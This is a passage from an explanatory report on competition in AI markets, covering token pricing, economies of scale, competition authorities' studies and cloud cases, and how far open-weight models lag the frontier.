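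Small entrants can still affect prices. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, which was almost unknown when it released R1 in January 2025 and offered access for about a tenth of the price of other leading models. An established developer may cut its prices to keep customers from switching to such an entrant, and if it succeeds, the entrant's market share stays small.

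A high market share doesn't prove that competition is weak. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win more customers. For safety, the number of developers helps show how many companies could release a dangerous model. Market shares are more useful for estimating how many companies a government would need to reach to cover most use.

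### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for performance equal to GPT-4's fell about a thousandfold in two years, a much larger drop than the OECD's 80%. The two figures are compatible because the OECD's price index covers the whole market, while the thousandfold drop is for one fixed level of quality, which developers find easier to match every year.

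Customers have mostly used the savings to buy better models. On OpenRouter, the average price paid during 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Cheap models are available, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens, one-eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2.

Even after an 80% price cut, a task costs more if it uses over five times as many tokens. Suppose a chatbot answers a legal question with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 2 cents. The price then falls to $2 per million, but the customer gives the question to an agent that searches for cases, drafts a letter and checks it. If the agent uses 500,000 tokens, the task costs $1, fifty times as much. The customer may be getting good value, but a small business that hoped falling prices would make advanced AI affordable could still face a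 larger bill.

### The economic case for a few winners

The economists Korinek and Vipra have studied concentration since their 2023 paper *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. According to Fideres, they expect generative AI to follow the pattern of earlier digital platform markets, which began with many entrants and ended with one or two dominant firms. The OECD cites their later work, and work by the economists Hagiu and Wright, on how an early lead can reinforce itself.

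The simplest reason is that training a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If training costs *F*, the developer sells *Q* tokens, and serving each token costs *c*, then:

average cost per token = *F* ÷ *Q* + *c*

Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion on training and $2 per million tokens on serving. The larger one sells 5,000 trillion tokens, so training adds $1 per million and its average cost is $3. The smaller one sells a tenth as many, so training adds $10 per million and its average cost is $12. If the larger one charges $4 per million tokens and the smaller one matches that price, the larger one makes $1 on every million tokens and the smaller one loses $8.

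The smaller company can survive if it spends less on training. If it spent $500 million, its average cost would also be $3. André and colleagues note that DeepSeek built R1 for a fraction of what other leading models had cost, which suggests that matching an existing model can be much cheaper than creating the first one. Leaders also have to keep paying for training, because each model stays ahead for only a few months. A rival that falls behind can catch up with its next model if it can afford to train one.

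Large developers may also pay less to serve each request. A chip can process many requests at once, so a popular model leaves less of the chip's capacity unused than a model with only occasional users. Large developers probably have a smaller advantage over open-weight models, because cloud companies can run those for many customers.

Data could also reinforce a lead, because users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this loop to find how strong it must be for a competitive oligopoly to become a winner-takes-all market. The simulation shows that such a tipping point can exist, but ChatGPT's record suggests the real market hasn't reached it. In May 2025 ChatGPT had ten times the web visits of its nearest rival and presumably far more data from users, but it then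 lost 22 percentage points of market share in 17 months.

One reason may be that developers now depend less on data from ordinary users. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on about 600,000 synthetic examples, and that newer training methods need carefully designed tasks more than huge quantities of text. But personal data can still discourage customers from switching. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations is more useful than a new one, and Küsters and Kullas say users can't transfer that history to another developer's model.

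Fideres worries more about business customers, who build software, train staff and set up agents around one model. A rival model might then have to be far better before they would switch. This could explain why so many Azure customers stayed with one model. But AI is getting good at rewriting software and could do much of the work of switching.

Capital seems to be a larger barrier than data. In mid-2026, Fideres wrote that no developer of large language models was yet profitable on its own. Anthropic reportedly expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026, and Amazon had committed up to $33 billion to it and $50 billion to OpenAI. Very few start-ups can raise that much, and those that do often raise it from companies that already own the chips. The OECD also lists specialized skills as a scarce input. Rich companies can outbid others for researchers, but researchers can take their knowledge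 to a competitor.

Küsters and Kullas warned in 2024 that high fixed costs and vertical integration could harm competition. Two years later they judged that foundation models had become notably more competitive than they expected, though compute remained the worst bottleneck. High costs do appear to keep most companies out of frontier development, but several companies can afford them, so there is no single winner.

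### Can AI-assisted research let the leaders pull away?

This could change if the strongest models greatly speed up the research behind the next ones. The OECD lists self-improving AI among the features of the market that could keep leading developers ahead. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, used internal company data to examine this possibility at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

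If a leader is four months of progress ahead of a follower and only the leader doubles its speed, the lead grows to 16 months over the next year, because the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old pace while the follower makes 12. If both double their speed, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower can reach the leader's current level in two months instead of four.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with OpenAI or Google, so its estimate can't show which case is closer to reality. Both rivals also have strong models to help their researchers. Smaller developers can get some of the benefit by buying access to the models Anthropic sells, but they can't use the models it keeps for itself, and they have much less compute for testing the ideas that AI produces.

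Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. If Anthropic is right, it knows something useful that at least some of its competitors don't. METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than in open-ended work such as deciding which research to pursue.

AI-assisted research seems more likely, at first, to widen the lead that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have over smaller developers than to let one of the three pull ahead of the others. An early sign would be fewer new companies matching the leaders' best models, even as the leaders continued to overtake one another. The OECD's count might not show this, since it would keep rising as long as newcomers released good, cheap models.

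## What have competition authorities found and done?

Competition authorities began warning about AI markets in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They worried mainly that companies with a strong position in chips, cloud services or popular software would use it to dominate the market for AI models too. The authorities ordered no changes as part of their studies. By late 2026, two later cases were nearing a decision: a European one about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and a British one about Microsoft's business software.

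### The official studies

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), France's Autorité de la concurrence, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Japan Fair Trade Commission and the Competition Commission of India have all studied the industry.

| Study | Main question | Main evidence | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, September 2023 | How might foundation models affect competition and consumers? | Research and talks with companies | The market could develop well if companies followed certain principles |
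| UK, April 2024 | What had changed? | More of the same, plus a map of partnerships | Large technology companies could restrict competition in three linked ways |
| France, June 2024 | Is generative AI competitive, especially in chips and cloud? | Public consultation and interviews | Barriers to entry are high, and Nvidia and the large clouds need watching |
| US, January 2025 | What is in the deals between cloud companies and AI developers? | Answers and documents that the FTC ordered from five companies | The deals could limit rivals' access to inputs and make developers dependent |
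| Japan, June 2025 | Where could generative AI raise competition problems? | Submissions and interviews | Some conduct could become a problem, but the report accused no company |
| India, October 2025 | How does AI affect competition across the economy? | Surveys and interviews, many with start-ups | Data and compute are barriers, and pricing algorithms could help firms collude |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sounded much more concerned in its second report, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), than in its first. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in the press release, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." One reason was the CMA's map of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The map counted a small investment the same as Microsoft's billions in OpenAI, so it showed how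 many developers the six companies had ties to but not how much influence they had over them.

The FTC had better evidence on influence because it could demand confidential contracts. It examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which the FTC said involved more than $20 billion of investment. All three cloud companies also built their own AI models. FTC staff found that the investors had gained shares of revenue and some rights to be consulted, and that the developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

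Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican FTC commissioner, only partly supported the report, and his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed AI's promise for innovation and productivity. Lawyers disagreed about what would follow under President Trump. In *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, Squire Patton Boggs expected closer scrutiny of the AI industry because Trump and the Republican commissioners wanted tougher enforcement against large technology companies. Seven months later, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain.

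India's study has the least to do with frontier models. Most of the start-ups it surveyed built applications, and it recommended that companies audit their own AI systems for anticompetitive effects. France's authority focused more on chips than the others did. It worried about developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Those investments give Nvidia a reason to favor some customers over others.

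### Withholding compute or data

A theory of harm is an account of how a company's conduct could damage competition. The simplest one in these studies is foreclosure, in which a cloud company that rents chips to competing AI developers shuts one of them out. This would work only if the developer had few alternatives and the cloud company gained more from weakening a rival than it lost by turning away a customer.

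Take Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, rents chips to it and sells models of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amazon makes a profit of $3 billion a year from renting chips to Anthropic. If it refused to continue, Anthropic would lose $4 billion of sales while it looked for other chips. Most of those customers would go to OpenAI or Google, but a tenth of the sales would go to Amazon, which would keep half as profit. Refusing makes Amazon better off only if:

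profit from customers who switch to Amazon + profit from renting the chips to someone else > profit from renting to Anthropic

If nobody else wants the chips, the left side is $0.2 billion, and Amazon would be giving up $3 billion to get it. During a chip shortage, Amazon might rent them to someone else at a profit of $2.9 billion. The left side is then $3.1 billion, so refusing is more profitable. Foreclosure is therefore a more realistic worry in a year like 2026, when chips were scarce, than when they are plentiful.

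Amazon has also invested in Anthropic. If it owned 10% of the company, and the lost sales cost Anthropic $2 billion in profit, Amazon would bear $0.2 billion of that loss, enough to make refusing unprofitable. The same stake would give Amazon a small extra reason to treat Anthropic's competitors badly.

The argument also applies to data. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. One concern was that Google could train its own models on YouTube videos while its terms stopped rival developers from doing so.

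### Influence without a merger

When the FTC published the staff report, it warned that partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of important inputs and reveal sensitive information. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how this could happen.

Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onward, and for years Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI built its systems around Azure, so leaving would have meant renegotiating a contract and moving a lot of software. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products and, as a supplier and investor, could learn about OpenAI's plans. Other developers had to find chips without a similar backer. The partnership might therefore have let Microsoft influence one competitor's decisions and put others at a disadvantage without acquiring any of them.

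Merger law is poorly suited to a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI because it depends on a change in control, so a partner's influence can grow for years without triggering a review. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review the partnership as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained actual control.

The CMA also dropped its review of Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold and the two companies' combined share of supply didn't meet the other test. The CMA didn't find that the deal was harmless. By early 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion, so if even 1% of its sales were in the UK, it would be well over the threshold. The tests measure current sales, and a young AI developer may make its most important deals before it has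 many sales.

### Tying AI to existing products

A company can also add its AI to a product that customers already have. Suppose an office pays for Microsoft's Word and Excel, and Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant at no extra charge. A competing assistant costs £15 a month per person. Even if it is better than Copilot, the office will buy it only if the improvement is worth £15 a month per person. The office benefits from a free assistant today, but may have fewer to choose from later if competitors stop selling theirs.

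In 2024, the CMA named office software and mobile platforms as priorities for its new digital powers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI Foundation Models*. These powers let the CMA give a company "strategic market status" (SMS) and then set binding rules for its conduct. It gave Apple and Google this status for their mobile platforms in October 2025 and opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026.

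The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is investigating Microsoft's business software, which it says has more than 15 million commercial users in the UK. It is examining bundling, default settings and whether other companies' products work properly with Microsoft's. Officials are particularly worried that rival AI providers may find it hard to connect to widely used business systems, according to Computing's *UK watchdog launches Microsoft business software investigation*. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status. A final decision is due in February 2027, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*.

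Other cases concern how AI reaches consumers. In September 2025, a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, having earlier ruled that the company illegally maintained a search monopoly. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating a Meta policy that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy.

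### The British cloud decision

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation* on July 31, 2025, after nearly two years. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on infrastructure cloud (rented computing and storage). Their shares alone add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, which is enough to make the market highly concentrated by US standards. The CMA objected to the fees customers pay to move data out of a cloud (egress fees), technical barriers between clouds, and the way Microsoft licensed its software for use on rivals' clouds. The decision recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status.

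On March 25, 2026, the CMA's board decided not to pursue those investigations for now. It accepted voluntary, non-binding commitments from both companies to reduce egress fees and make their services work better with others. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) says the agency chose its tools to have the greatest effect as quickly and proportionately as possible. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* says the likely factors included the speed at which AI was changing and the government's instruction to focus on economic growth.

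The decision surprised many lawyers, and Macfarlanes expected more questions about whether the CMA was underusing its powers, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around use*. Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud investigation, called the decision sensible and pragmatic in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Smaller cloud companies complained about how public bodies buy cloud services. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* reports claims that some public contracts were not fairly put out to tender.

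In October 2026 the CMA reviewed the voluntary steps Amazon and Microsoft had taken and concluded that they could do more to improve choice. Its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) shows that in November the CMA was gathering evidence on tools for managing who can log in to cloud systems and on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across large groups of computers. A program built around one cloud's version of these tools can be hard to move to another cloud.

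Lower egress fees will probably help ordinary businesses more than frontier developers. A developer would pay $500,000 to move 10 million gigabytes of data at 5 cents per gigabyte. That could deter a small start-up, but it is trivial for a company spending billions of dollars a year on compute. Easier switching also doesn't increase the supply of chips that frontier developers need.

### The European cloud cases

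The European Commission is considering binding rules for the same two companies. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission normally identifies gatekeepers partly by counting users, which works better for an app store than for a cloud service whose customers are companies. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure should be gatekeepers anyway. It is also investigating whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud services.

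In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published on June 25, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Amazon and Microsoft should be designated gatekeepers, partly because of AI. It found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses chose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own systems. It also cited high switching costs and the two companies' investment, which had outpaced competitors'.

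*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that a draft decision would confirm these findings. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to stop favoring their own products, make their services work with rivals' services, and let customers move their data. Breaking the rules could cost up to 10% of global sales, or 20% for repeat offenses. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission still hadn't designated either service, although two unnamed sources had told Reuters that it would.

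Google is not a target in either cloud case, even though it owns more AI compute than any other company. The authorities chose targets based on position in the whole cloud market, where Google is smaller than Amazon and Microsoft, but an investigation into AI compute alone might have started with Google.

### The companies' reply

Amazon and Microsoft say competition is already working. When the European investigations opened, Microsoft described the region's cloud sector as innovative. AWS argued that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could discourage investment. The Act does address some of the same issues, because it bans charges for switching cloud providers from January 12, 2027.

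The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that has received funding from Google, makes a more detailed case. It points out that the UK examined the same companies with more evidence and chose voluntary commitments. It also objects that the Commission is close to designating cloud services before finishing its study of whether the obligations fit them. That objection seems fair, since companies would have six months to comply with rules that might then change. The British comparison is less persuasive because the UK inquiry recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules, and the CMA's board then chose something milder. Even the CCIA (2026), a trade association funded by technology companies including Amazon and Google, described the board as rejecting the inquiry's recommendation.

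Critics of the cloud companies think the Commission is right to act. In *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, accuses Amazon and Microsoft of locking in customers and overcharging European businesses and governments.

The companies' best evidence is about AI models, where the OECD found falling prices and many new developers. But a business with many models to choose from can still find it expensive to leave the cloud provider that stores its data. Competition between models is therefore weak evidence of whether the cloud market needs new rules.

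### How the early warnings turned out

Cloud companies have mostly not withheld compute from rival developers, despite fears that they would. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to competitors. Chips did become scarce and expensive, but probably more because of demand from the leading labs than because any cloud company refused to supply rivals.

Exclusive partnerships have also weakened, and OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft alone for compute. But the financial ties have grown much larger. Amazon alone has committed up to $83 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic, more than four times what the FTC counted across all three partnerships. It is harder for any one investor to control a developer that has several big investors. But an investor with stakes in two leading developers has less reason to want them to compete hard on price.

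The authorities' warning that large companies could use their existing products to crush start-ups was partly right. Google's existing products helped Gemini win a much larger share of chatbot visits. But this made Gemini the strongest competitor to ChatGPT, which was far ahead at the time, and left the chatbot market less concentrated. Claude grew without any such help. Tying AI to existing products could still do harm in business software, where Microsoft's position is much stronger and switching is harder.

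The studies did not predict how far OpenAI and Anthropic would themselves lead the industry. Of the six large technology companies at the center of the CMA's map, only Google is clearly a leading developer of frontier models today. OpenAI and Anthropic were the dependent partners in the FTC's report, but they now compete with their investors for business customers.

The authorities could not measure some other effects. No one can count the start-ups that founders never launched because they expected to lose to Google or Microsoft. Contracts show an investor's formal rights but not how often a developer avoids a decision that its investor would dislike. OpenAI might have grown more slowly, or not at all, without Microsoft's money, so comparing it with an imaginary independent OpenAI is mostly guesswork.

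### Did any authority weigh safety?

None of the five authorities' studies examined whether more competition would make AI safer or more dangerous. When the CMA began its review in 2023, it said the government and other regulators were considering safety and security, among other issues. Lewis Silkin's *AI apocalypse or market domination* (2024) similarly contrasted the CMA's worries about market power with other people's fears of catastrophe. The CMA's principles included accountability for what models produce, but as a matter of consumer protection. The European Commission mentions secure cloud services in its 2026 findings, but it means services that European businesses can rely on.

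This division of work makes sense while the cases are about egress fees and office software, but it would be harder to maintain if an authority took up access to the models themselves. Suppose Anthropic gave one security company access to Mythos but refused a competitor, which then complained. A competition authority would ask whether the refusal shut out a rival, while a safety regulator would ask whether the refused company could be trusted with a model that finds software flaws. Ordering Anthropic to treat all applicants equally might fix the competition problem by weakening the control that keeps the model away from attackers.

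## How close are open-weight models to the frontier, and who releases them?

The best open-weight models usually match the best closed models within four to ten months. The lag depends on the skill being tested and on whether developers could see the test questions in advance. Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models, and in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that could affect future releases.

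### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of model capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. An open-weight model's gap in months is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The first closed model in the table to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind.

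A tiny change in a score can move this kind of estimate by months. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, came out two weeks before Kimi K2.6 and scored 149.94, just short of GPT-5, which puts its lag at eight months. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been six months, measured from the October release of GPT-5 Pro, the next closed model to beat. That difference is well within Epoch's margins of error, which are several points wide.

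Epoch AI avoids this problem with a looser rule. It re-estimates all the scores many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the runs. Calculated for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the lag averaged four months. It would have averaged six if Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher.

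Averaging the lag over days matters because it grows between releases. By the simple count, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release and more than six by May 28.

The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag is shorter than that partly because the frontier barely moved in the three months after GPT-5, so an open-weight model that matched GPT-5 also nearly matched the best model available three months later.

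### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI has also estimated lags for particular skills, as has AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Estimate | Published | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
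| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months. Epoch AI also revised its scores in between. Moonshot's Kimi K2 went from 134.8 in the October 2025 table to 140.6 in the May 2026 one, a change nearly as large as the gap between open and closed models.

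Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on private benchmarks, whose makers keep the questions secret, than on public ones. The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model matching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to reach several scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Around the middle of 2026, the lag by this measure was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

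The most likely reason is that open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests more than the leading labs do, or let some of the questions slip into their training data. If so, the figure from private tests is closer to what a customer would notice. But it may be a little too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that sets up a model badly will lower its score.

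The lag also seems to be longer on longer tasks. On short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it was only as good as Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so by its tests open-weight models were catching up. Epoch's October figure comes from different tests and a newer model, so it can't be used to extend AISI's trend.

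All of these estimates measure past lags, and a future lag could be much longer. AISI reported that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. An open-weight model that is six months behind just before such a jump may need much more than six months to match the new closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

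### The models that nobody outside can test

Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public benchmark results exist for it, and the leading labs do not release everything they build. Anthropic limited Mythos-level models to selected organizations for about two months before releasing Fable 5 to the public. If an open-weight model matched Fable 5 six months after that release, Anthropic's selected partners would already have had that capability for about eight months, and its own staff for longer.

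The right starting date for measuring the lag depends on the question. For a business choosing between models, the lag starts at public release, when it can buy the newer model. For organizations that use gated access to fix their software before attackers get similar tools, it starts earlier, when that access begins. If labs hold models back for longer in future, the lag measured from public release could shrink even as the full lag grows.

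### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of building a model of any given quality falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences: more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect).

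Suppose that the cost of reaching any given level falls by two-thirds a year. A model that costs $9 billion today will cost $3 billion next year and $1 billion the year after, when a developer with $1 billion to spend can build it. But a leader that still has $9 billion can by then build a model that would have cost $81 billion at the start. The smaller developer has caught up with the leader's old model and is as far behind its new one as ever. In general:

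lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

With these numbers, the lag is log 9 ÷ log 3, or two years. It stays there as long as the two budgets and the rate of progress don't change, and it grows if the leader's budget rises faster than the follower's.

The leader's advantage matters less if extra compute stops producing improvements that users notice, or if users already have what they need. A programmer who wants to read and understand every line of code may be happy with a year-old model, because the main benefit of a stronger one is that it can work longer without supervision.

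The formula fits the real figures poorly, though. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Less than seven months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher but was trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. If efficiency triples every year, it would less than double in seven months. Epoch calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, Moonshot would have needed far less compute than the formula predicts.

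So followers have some other advantage, most obviously that they can learn from the leaders. They can read the published research, hire people who know what worked, and try only the approaches that seem promising, which spares them from paying for many of the experiments that failed. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released o1-preview, other developers knew that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth the money.

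### How much does distillation explain?

A developer behind the frontier can also learn directly from a leading model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains its own model on the rest. DeepSeek has done this openly with its own R1 model, using R1's answers to train versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

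Distillation is cheap compared with training a frontier model from scratch. Buying 600,000 answers from Fable 5.2, as many as the synthetic examples used to train R1, would cost a developer $120,000 at 5,000 tokens per answer and $40 per million tokens. The leading labs' terms forbid using their models this way, but a developer can spread its questions over many accounts to make this harder to detect.

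CNAS (2026) lists distillation of American models among the ways Chinese developers build theirs, alongside smuggled chips and data centers abroad. Many plausibly use distillation, but it is less clear how much it helps, because the same lag of several months would appear if followers were copying published ideas instead.

Distillation may not be the main reason the lag is short. A model trained on another's answers should approach its teacher but will rarely overtake it. Closed developers also tend to hide most of their models' reasoning, so a follower sees the answer but not all the steps. And the answers are useful only for the last stage of training. The follower first needs a capable base model trained on trillions of tokens, which still takes thousands of chips. The evidence seems to me to best fit Pilz, Heim and Brown's framework, which suggests that falling costs explain much of the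 short lag, and that learning from leaders, by distillation or otherwise, makes it shorter than budgets alone would predict.

How followers catch up matters for release decisions. Gated access would slow them down if distillation is important, because nobody can distill a model they cannot query, but it would do much less if ideas and hiring are more important.

### From Llama to Kimi

In July 2024 the strongest open-weight model was American. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, and its last two columns compare each model with the closed models in the same data.

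| Released | Open-weight model | Developer | ECI | Points behind the best closed model | Months since a closed model first scored as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 129.1 | 1.0 | 1 or 2 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 139.9 | 3.0 | 1 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 145.8 | 1.6 | 3 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
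| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 | 6.1 | 5 |

Meta's next release, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.1 in April 2025, well below the model DeepSeek had published in January. A year later Meta released Muse Spark only through an API. It scored 155.1, and if Meta had published the weights, it would have been the strongest open-weight model by more than three points.

Other American companies publish weights, but not for their best models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, on August 5, 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150, without publishing the weights. Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models but sells access to Gemini. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models because anyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips, which Nvidia sells.

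Chinese developers have more to gain from publishing their best work. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of compute. When foreign companies run a Chinese model on their own chips, its developer doesn't have to supply the compute. Chinese chip makers also get a widely used model to design for. And the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

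The strongest sign of progress was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it had displaced Anthropic's five-week-old Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). It was the first Chinese model to do so.

A five-week lag on one leaderboard does not mean Chinese models had nearly caught up overall, because frontend coding is a narrow skill for which developers can easily collect examples and check results. Three months later, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was still six to seven months behind. But Kimi K3 makes it hard to argue that open-weight developers can only imitate, at least in the areas they care most about.

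### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a computer has to keep all of them in fast memory to run the model at a reasonable speed. They take up 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or 1,400 gigabytes if stored less precisely at 4 bits each.

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed version needs at least 18 chips, plus more for the text that users send. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 18 chips cost about $470,000 a year. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so the compressed version would need 44 of those.

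Large open-weight models often use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. Using fewer parameters per token makes a model faster and cheaper to run, but all the parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may need a different set.

A cloud company can split the cost of those chips among thousands of customers, and a large business could afford its own, but almost nobody will run Kimi K3 at home. People with ordinary hardware have to use smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. Their users are therefore further behind the frontier than the four months usually cited.

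### Who uses open-weight models?

American companies use Chinese open-weight models despite the rivalry between the two governments. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead.

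CNAS similarly argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. Both sources are trying to persuade the government to act, and a list of well-known companies doesn't show how much those companies use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, could use one for a single customer service tool or for half of its software.

Better figures are hard to get. A company that downloads a model can run it privately for years without the developer knowing, and a hobbyist may download ten models and never use them. Visits to DeepSeek's chatbot don't measure total use either, because they leave out everyone who runs its models elsewhere. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expect the spread of Chinese open-weight models to change which countries rely on whom for technology, and they urge governments to find out how people use the models before making policy.

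### Will the supply last?

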